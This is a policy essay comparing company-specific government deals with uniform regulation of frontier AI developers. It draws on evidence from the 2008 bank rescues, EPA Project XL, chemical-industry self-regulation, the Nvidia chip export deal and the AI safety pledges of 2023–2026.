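# Bespoke Deals versus Uniform Rules in Governing Frontier AI Developers

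## What counts as a deal and what counts as a rule

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments influence these companies in two broad ways. They negotiate bespoke deals, which are arrangements between a government body and one company, whether or not they are legally binding. They also make uniform rules, which are statutes and regulations that put the same published duties on every company meeting a stated definition. Governments often use several mixed forms that fall between the two.

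American policy in mid-2026 was mostly bespoke. The Trump administration had entered office opposed to AI regulation, and Congress had set no clear national rules. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, published the week of the June G7 summit, described "an ad hoc system of company-specific interventions", mixed with voluntary frameworks and executive actions, and with few published standards. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models, and OpenAI had narrowed the launch of a new model at the government's request. Companies that had wanted less regulation now wanted more. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, said that Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had described companies as needing a formal process and hoping to avoid "a one-off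 license". Some firms were afraid to press for clarity in case the White House responded with export controls.

Few companies develop frontier AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of the others, which include Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The paper takes its list of dangers from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: people may misuse a model, for instance in a cyber or biological attack; a model may malfunction, and humans may even lose control of it; and wide use may disrupt society, for instance through mass job losses. Misuse became a concrete danger for Washington in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities.

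*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, gives two reasons for governments to focus on developers even though the harm happens elsewhere. Dangerous capabilities will often appear first in general-purpose frontier systems, and developers have remedies that their customers lack, such as changing the training data or teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. The study also points out that many regulated products face controls at several stages of their life, in answer to the common objection that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. Officials therefore want to see models early, and sometimes to delay them or limit who gets them. Only the developer can give them early access, and delaying or restricting a model requires either a legal power or the developer's consent. Officials bargain with developers when the law provides neither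 the access nor the power they need.

A rule must also define who it covers, whereas a government negotiating a deal can simply choose which developers to approach. Some laws use a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues for covering developers instead of individual models, because a modern system's abilities come from a mixture of the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power behind it.

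### From contract to statute

The instruments form a rough scale, from terms that one company alone has to terms that a whole class of companies shares.

| Instrument | Who shares the terms | Legal force | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract terms | One company | Binding on both sides | Often confidential |
| Testing agreement: a developer lets a government body evaluate its models, often before release | One company, though others may have similar terms | Varies; the developer enters by choice | The agreement is usually known, its text often not |
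| Settlement with an enforcement agency | One company | Usually binding | Often public |
| Joint pledge: several companies sign an identical list of promises | Every signer | None | Usually public |
| Code of practice | Every signer | Voluntary to sign, but may help to show compliance with a statute | Public |
| Regulation or statute | Every company that meets the definition | Binding | Public |

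In practice, terms can be company-specific or common, secret or public, and legally binding or not, in any combination. The table lists the usual cases, which suggest that company-specific terms tend to be secret and common terms tend to be public and legally binding.

The White House accord on AI safety practices is public and has the same text for every signer, but it has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and President Trump published it the same day (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Enforcement is up to the signers. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump,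 top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Terms can also be the same for every company and still be secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to "covered frontier models", those it judges to have advanced cyber capabilities. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of access and the final order asked for 30, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Officials finished the framework in early August. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that officials disclosed the details only to the companies at a White House meeting, and that the threshold that makes a model "covered" is classified. The White House had still not released the text when Conner (2026) wrote about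 it in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. The terms may well be the same for everybody, but companies that weren't at the meeting have no way to read them.

*The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation* (Zaring, 2023) describes American bank regulation as heavy, secret and free from review by the courts. A deal with one company can also be both binding and public. In 1979 the US government arranged a rescue of the carmaker Chrysler, and Congress ratified it.

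It can be hard to tell how binding an instrument is. The June order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, yet the Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because developers had just watched the government restrict Anthropic's models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly told Yicai that the arrangement is a system of soft compliance that leaves a company no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Although the Center is a firm critic of this administration, it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and its inference about pressure is plausible. To judge how voluntary an instrument is, it helps to know what happens to a company that declines.

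Orders to a single company, such as the June export controls, are hard to place on the scale from deals to rules. They are not deals, because nobody negotiates them. But they apply to only one firm, and that firm usually has to negotiate to get them lifted.

### Three tests

A safety behaviour is verifiable if someone outside the company can confirm that it took place. That depends on whether the duty is public, whether an outsider checks compliance, whether anyone publishes the result, and whether a breach has a consequence. An instrument can do well on some of these and badly on others. Under a testing agreement, skilled government evaluators may test an unreleased model and publish nothing, so the public has to trust the government instead of the company. A statute may make a duty public without anyone checking compliance. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while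 they run, points out that some technical attestations mean little without a trusted third party to verify them, which pure self-regulation does not provide. Verification matters because pausing development costs so much that developers have a strong incentive to comply superficially, as the scholar Jonas Schuett has described.

Favouritism means treating similar companies differently for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose. Different treatment alone does not prove it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. That may be good or bad policy, but the exemption covers a category of models and is not a favour to one firm. The test for favouritism is whether a government treats similar companies alike under stated criteria, gives its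 reasons, and is subject to some form of review.

Deals are prone to inconsistency, and review of them is weak. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes the legal scholars Steven Davidoff and David Zaring as observing that dealmakers do not always value consistency and prefer to finish one transaction and move on to the next. Their later article, *Transactional Administration* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring 2018), explains that a competitor who loses out from someone else's deal may have grounds to sue, but may prefer to keep quiet and seek its own deal. The Center for American Progress offers a hypothetical about "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a model before the general public. An administration could secretly give early access to its own party's national committee and deny it to the other's. The Center's paper has no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders would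 struggle to detect it without published criteria.

The third test is entry, meaning whether a new company can learn the terms in advance, obtain them, and bear the cost. On the first point, a coalition of more than two dozen groups from left and right warned in September 2026 that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption for open models weakens the complaint somewhat, since a developer outside the review does not have to pay for it, but the exemption does not cover a small company with a closed model. Statutes tend to have the opposite strengths and weaknesses: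 anyone can read them without an invitation, but the cost of compliance may weigh more on a firm with thirty employees than on one with thirty thousand, unless the threshold leaves the small firm out.

### The best case for each

Speed is the most obvious argument for deals. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring are wary of government by deal but accept it during a financial crisis, when nobody can know in advance what remedy will be needed. Ordinary rulemaking requires public notice and a comment period, and the agency must often then defend the rule in court. A new model can change what attackers can do before any of these steps is finished.

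Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the identical promises in the 2023 White House pledge suited some signers poorly. For example, companies that mostly do not develop models had promised to secure model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or to one layer of the supply chain. They also note that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk.

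Negotiation can also be confidential, and a developer may show a weakness to an evaluator who will keep it private. Zaring's work on banks gives this limited support. Zaring argues that the banks' prosperity under secret supervision challenges the assumption that openness and judicial review make regulation better, but banks can prosper without the banking system being safe.

Voluntary practice can serve as a model for legislation. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), these frameworks informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York.

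The case for uniform rules starts from competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how frontier developers design their own commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them alone. Safety work costs money, so when one company weakens its standards, its rivals have a reason to follow. A deal with a single company doesn't remove this pressure and could increase it, because the company that accepts demanding terms pays for them while its competitors do not. A rule imposes the same duty on all the competitors it covers at the same time.

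Rules also give people outside the negotiations a say, because the public hears about a proposed regulation and can object, and courts can review the result. Some scholars reply that an elected president has enough democratic legitimacy and can coordinate policy better than scattered agencies. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring answer that an executive acting alone is more likely to misjudge what the public wants, and that the usual reason for skipping procedures doesn't apply outside an emergency. For everyday deals, they would require the government to publish the contract, take time over it, have a legal basis, and treat similar firms alike. They admit that a court might not require these safeguards, but Congress could probably enact most of them.

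Much of the disagreement is about whether frontier AI is an emergency. After a financial crisis, ordinary law returns. But if each new generation of models brings a new alarm, ordinary law may not return, and emergency deals would become the normal way to govern. Either approach can also fail to deliver what its supporters expect. Deals made in haste can prove rigid later, and a statute can be too vague to enforce.

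### Why the two are hard to compare

If companies with testing agreements turn out to publish more about safety than companies without them, the agreements may be the cause. But the companies that signed may already have been more careful and would have published anyway. The best evidence on pledges has this selection problem.

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments. All 16 had signed, so the study has no non-signers for comparison. Earlier signers tended to score higher, and the top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. But those six were also among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023. The early signers and the Forum members are almost the same companies, so the scores can't be used to separate the effect of the pledge from the kind of company that makes one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this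 gap and want companies to report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed anything.

Statutes have a similar problem. If lawmakers model a duty on frameworks that leading developers have already published, those developers will already comply when the law takes effect, and their compliance will be weak evidence of what the law achieved. The law's effect is easier to see in companies that had no framework before, or in a company that later wanted to weaken its framework but was prevented by the law.

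The two approaches also affect each other. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that developers were cooperating with the White House partly "to avoid more draconian steps". On the same day, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If a company signs a deal because it fears a harsher rule, the threat of that rule partly explains its behaviour, and the deal may stop working once the threat is no longer credible.

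The public record is biased against deals. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so a zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. A disclosure law would raise such scores even if conduct stayed the same, while confidential testing could improve conduct without changing them. Better evidence comes from cases where a company did something burdensome that it had previously declined to do, or where a deal and a statute covered the same conduct by the same company.

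## What firm-by-firm bargaining did in other industries

American officials bargained with individual companies long before frontier AI existed. They have made deals with banks, chemical plants and chip factories, and scholars have had time to study the results.

### The bank rescues of 2008

In 2008 the US government had to decide within days whether to save several failing financial firms. At first it had no general statute for rescuing them, so it negotiated deals instead. Davidoff and Zaring's *Regulation by Deal* (2009) examined the rescues one at a time, beginning with the investment bank Bear Stearns.

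Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Skeel (2013) recounts that as clients withdrew their money, the bank's chief executive called a prominent lawyer, who alerted Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The chief executive failed to find new financing and proposed a deal to JPMorgan Chase, with Geithner heavily involved. More arrangements followed in the autumn.

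| Firm | What the government did | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, March | Arranged a sale to JPMorgan Chase, with about $29 billion of Federal Reserve financing | The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (mortgage companies), September | Took control, and supplied capital in return for preferred stock paying 10% | A housing statute passed that July |
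| Lehman Brothers, September | Found no buyer and let it go bankrupt | Officials later said they had no power to lend |
| AIG (insurer), September | Lent $85 billion in return for a stake of almost 80% | The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power |
| Nine large banks, October | Bought $125 billion of preferred stock on standard terms | The bailout statute of October 2008 |

The deals were fast but inconsistent. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the government rescued AIG the next day. Davidoff and Zaring concluded that officials sometimes stretched the law but never truly broke it. The government's team, largely made up of investment bankers, used contracts to avoid some legal constraints but still found a statute to cite for each step. Two other legal scholars, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, thought the law had constrained officials very little.

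The October statute gives some support to both sides. Posner and Vermeule write that the Treasury asked Congress for about $700 billion and open-ended discretion over how to spend it. The House voted the plan down, markets fell, and Congress then passed a bailout law. Officials did go to Congress for authority, but the authority they received made more deals possible. A statute that mainly gives an official money and discretion does not end bargaining.

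Courts did not interfere at first. Judges in Delaware and New York declined to intervene in the Bear Stearns sale. Davidoff (2008), in *Puzzled by the government's response to the financial crisis*, noted that dealmakers were testing the limits of contract clauses that lock in a buyer, assuming Delaware's courts were unlikely to stop them.

Ten years on, the financial results looked good. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring cite an estimate that the government paid out $623 billion and got back about $698 billion. They add that the estimate doesn't account for the risk to taxpayers that the investments would fail.

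The deals with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac turned out worse. In 2012, when both companies were profitable again, the government replaced the 10% dividend it was owed with a claim on all their profits, and went on to collect $182.4 billion. Shareholders sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed most of their claims but let some contract claims continue. The government had taken over the two companies quickly and without much reflection, and then could not find a way out. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring therefore advise officials to write flexibility into any crisis deal, because renegotiating is harder once ordinary law has returned. They also warn that a company may hesitate to sue a government that can retaliate. *After the Deal* (2014), their earlier paper on the mortgage companies, accepts that regulation by deal may have helped save the economy, but finds that the government ignored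 many basic principles of corporate and administrative law.

### Exemptions for one factory at a time

The Clinton administration announced Project XL in 1995 as a series of 50 experiments run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It was not a response to an emergency. A company would propose a deal for a particular site, under which the EPA would relax certain rules and the company would commit to better environmental results than those rules would have produced. The EPA meant to build the successful experiments into its general regulations.

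Some companies saved money through individual deals. According to the EPA, Intel got a single permit that limited total air pollution from a whole facility. As long as the site stayed under the limit, Intel could change equipment and processes without 30 to 50 separate reviews a year, which saved it millions of dollars in production delays. The paper company Weyerhaeuser saved an estimated $176,000 in reporting costs early in its project.

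But the agreements were expensive to negotiate. Blackman and Mazurek's *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999) surveyed 11 projects and put the average fixed cost at over $450,000 per firm. According to *Tailored regulation*, a later economic analysis, the version they published in 2001 lowered the figure to about $325,000, not counting new equipment. A fixed cost is a smaller burden for a big company, and nearly all the firms in the sample were big.

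The EPA also decided from the start not to set firm standards or baselines for proposals. Reviews were erratic, and officials faced political pressure to approve projects quickly. Without a common baseline, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company's promised performance was better than the rules would have required. Congress never gave the EPA general authority to waive its rules for these sites, so participating companies also risked being sued to enforce the original requirements.

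Project XL was small by design, and its costs kept it from growing. Fifty sites is very few when the chemical industry alone had more than 3,600 facilities reporting toxic emissions. The EPA answered that other plants would copy what the pilot sites learned, and *Tailored regulation* notes that the agency called this its principal aim. On that view, a site-specific deal is useful mainly when it becomes a rule that everyone can use.

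### What a threat is worth

Project XL offered companies relief from existing rules. Where no rule exists, a regulator can still offer to hold off on making one. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this second kind of bargain in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and in a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

In the model, a company accepts a voluntary burden only if the burden costs no more than the mandate would cost multiplied by the probability of the mandate:

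C_v ≤ p × C_m

Here C_v is the cost of the voluntary deal, C_m is the cost of the mandate, and p is the probability that the mandate becomes law. Suppose a mandate would cost a company $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. Refusing a deal then has an expected cost of $30 million, so the company will agree to spend up to that much on one. If the chance of a mandate falls to 10%, the company will spend at most $10 million, and the regulator must settle for a weaker deal or none. If there is no chance of a mandate, the company will do only what it would have done anyway.

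The regulator also has a minimum it will accept. Suppose the company could provide the mandate's full protection for $80 million instead of $100 million if it chose its own methods, and that the cost is proportional to the protection provided. With a 30% chance of a mandate, a regulator who waits for the legislature can expect 30% of the full protection on average, which the company could provide for $24 million. Any deal costing between $24 million and $30 million is then better for both sides than waiting, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power. With a 10% chance of a mandate, the range drops to between $8 million and $10 million. The deal is still efficient in a narrow sense, but the public gets at most an eighth of the protection the mandate would have provided.

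These results depend on strong assumptions. The basic model has one company and one regulator, and both know the costs and the probability of a mandate. The company cares only about its expected costs and gains nothing in reputation. It keeps its promise, and signing removes the threat of a mandate. In practice, a company can lobby to make a mandate less likely, which may be cheaper than accepting the deal. A promise that nobody checks also costs the company less than the model assumes. Still, the developers who cooperated with the White House in May 2026 partly to avoid harsher measures behaved roughly as the model predicts.

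With more companies, free-riding becomes a problem, since each would like the others to do the work that prevents the mandate. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a shared emissions target or face a tax. In this model, some firms still have a reason to take part even though the rest free-ride. In another model, from *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the toughest negotiator among the firms essentially determines the outcome for all of them.

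*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) shows that voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments fall back on when political opposition makes a tax impossible. Earlier work had been more hopeful, treating them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. In the terms of the worked example, p is already close to zero when governments turn to these agreements, and the political opposition that blocked the mandate also weakens the deal.

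Regulators can also use rewards. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two EPA programmes. The EPA said companies would gain no leniency by joining its 33/50 programme for cutting toxic releases and attract no extra scrutiny by staying out. Its later Performance Track programme offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews. Such rewards can make a deal more attractive to a company than the threat alone would, but they also give officials favours to hand out.

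### Promises with and without an inspector

The best-known test of industry promises comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' opinion of the whole industry worsened over the decade. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

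King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the EPA's public records of toxic releases to test whether the programme changed anything. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and measured how far each facility's pollution was above or below the level they estimated for its size and industry. They could then compare members with non-members, a comparison missing from the evidence on the 2023 White House pledge.

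Firms that were dirtier than their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. So they were cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier.

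The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest this may have happened because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it, in which case membership partly protected companies from scrutiny.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is an industry body that sets standards for reactor operators and inspects them. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice chose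 to show the commission its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees's evidence is a detailed case study without the comparison group that King and Lenox had, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. But it shows how confidential inspection by peers can work when a public regulator is ready to act on the findings.

King and Lenox hypothesised from this contrast that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and are independent enough to penalise it. King has since made a similar argument in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which adds that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but the AI companies compete fiercely.

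### Rules that suit the regulated

None of this proves that a mandate would have done better. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Each company has much more at stake in its industry's regulation than each customer does, so companies organise and customers mostly don't. An organised industry can give politicians the votes and money they need, and in return it may ask for subsidies, limits on new entrants and substitute products, or help in keeping prices up.

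One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let a single new major carrier start up since its creation in 1938. Another was state limits on the weight of trucks, which tended to be stricter where trucks threatened the railways' business and looser where farmers relied on trucks. A uniform rule such as a weight limit can look neutral and still favour one group of companies. A legislature can choose the terms with particular companies in mind, or set a cost that only established firms can bear.

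The theory doesn't explain everything. In 1978 Congress opened the airline industry to new competitors, although most of the large carriers had opposed it. Baxter thinks that even the close relationship between large banks and their regulators is more complicated than capture. Stigler's argument also applies to deals, since a company that can influence a public rulemaking can presumably influence a private negotiation, where its competitors may not know what to object to.

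### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The most recent example involves Nvidia and AMD, which design most of the advanced AI chips made by American companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD would get export licences in exchange for giving the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

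Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 obsolete and saying the country should get something for releasing it. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. According to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers he had informed the administration that the company would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the payment. It is unclear whether AMD paid.

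On 8 December 2025 Trump announced new terms for more powerful chips, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China and AMD its MI325X in exchange for 25%. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained over the percentage. Taylor (2026), in *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*, reports that Huang testified under oath to a House committee that Trump had opened at 50% and Huang had countered with 15%. Taylor is a former official turned critic of Trump, but the account relies on Huang's testimony.

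The administration then turned the bargain into something closer to a rule. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The tariff covers only chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. A separate Commerce Department regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. Chips made abroad must therefore enter the United States on their way to China, and the government can collect its 25% when they do.

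Representative Gregory Meeks has said that Teter described Trump negotiating the payment with Huang in person. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the administration devised the tariff after Teter warned about the legal basis. An import tariff avoids the wording of the ban on export taxes, but a tariff aimed at goods that will then be exported invites much the same objection. The White House gives a different justification in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), which presents the tariff as a response to the national security risks of importing semiconductors.

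The January regulation also changed how officials decide on licences. Previously, they denied applications to sell such chips to China by default. They now consider applications case by case if the chip falls below published limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China as to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement defending the policy, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

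These conditions are public, apply to AMD as well as Nvidia, and relate to risk, unlike a percentage of revenue. An independent laboratory also checks the chips. But meeting the conditions only gets a company a review, which officials conduct in private and can still end with a refusal. The bureau issued the regulation without asking for public comment, as export control law allows.

Few outsiders could see how officials used that discretion until the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, says that companies asked to export 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026 and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged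 links to the Chinese military.

Far fewer chips have arrived. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China also controls imports, and in August it allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of the chips that Washington had licensed for the two companies had to stay outside the mainland.

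Taylor estimates that the government may have collected nearly $1 billion and says it has never accounted for the money. At 25%, that would mean almost $4 billion in sales. If the estimate is right, shipments must have grown a lot after July.

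## The joint pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

A joint pledge has the same terms for every signer, so no company can bargain over its own percentage as Nvidia did. But signers mostly check their own compliance, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care. Frontier developers have made three prominent pledges of this kind to governments, none with penalties: at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026.

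### The eight commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented the pledge as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order, but nobody undid the pledge, and Congress has not replaced it with a law.

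The table lists the commitments with the average scores that Wang and colleagues gave the 16 signers in their 2025 study.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Yes/no indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts probe systems for dangers before release | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information on risks with other companies, governments and researchers | 4 | 53% |
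| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | 3 | 23% |
| Outside reporting | Help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling | Develop watermarks or similar tools to identify AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what systems can and can't do, and their appropriate uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Study bias, privacy and other harms | 4 | 55% |
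| Society's challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

The wording was vague. Companies promised to protect children, for example, but the pledge didn't define what would count as doing so. In July 2023 it also covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company whose models trailed the leaders had promised very little. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

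### What the scores measured

To score such loose promises, Wang and colleagues turned phrases from the pledge into 30 yes/no indicators. The commitment to research on social risks became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To get that point, a company had to identify the team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest.

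The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off at the end of 2024.

A company earned a point only if its own published documents supported it, so press reports and leaks did not count. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did.

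The scoring was generous in some cases and strict in others. The 92% for labelling is inflated because companies with no audio or image models got full marks automatically, though the eight that had such models still averaged 83.9%. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to report security flaws, but got none because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

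Companies did worst on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The discrepancy seems to come from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies with zero. Some of the low scores may reflect justified secrecy, since describing defences in detail helps attackers. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators publicly, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

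Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and both got it through testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. So as far as outsiders could see, only the two companies that had also made individual deals kept this part of the joint pledge.

The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%. Extra time probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' businesses already suited the commitments better. Inflection's score fits that explanation. It was the only July signer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 36.7%, far below the other six and below the September average. This is weak evidence, because Inflection is only one company and Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024, but it does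 show that signing early didn't guarantee a high score. Companies also earned some points for things they had other reasons to do. For example, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which helps them market the models.

### Seoul and the first deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were narrower and easier to check. The first 16 signers included American companies such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but also France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the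 model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Naver published one later in 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft did so shortly before or during the Paris summit, which was the deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months but did not publish one until August 2025. Mistral AI and Zhipu had nothing comparable by the deadline. Eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed still had no published framework in December 2025.

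Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. It was harder to tell whether the company was following it, and the main disputes were about reports on particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August.

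These disputes were hard to settle because the pledge required openness about safety work but set no date for reports on individual models. The companies also decided for themselves which models were at the frontier. No government or court was responsible for ruling on complaints, so the only consequence was bad publicity. The publicity may have had some effect, since Google and xAI eventually published their reports. California and New York later made publishing a safety framework a legal duty.

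### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Each Seoul signer set its own thresholds and could rewrite its own framework. Anthropic had gone further than most in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it removed that unilateral commitment.

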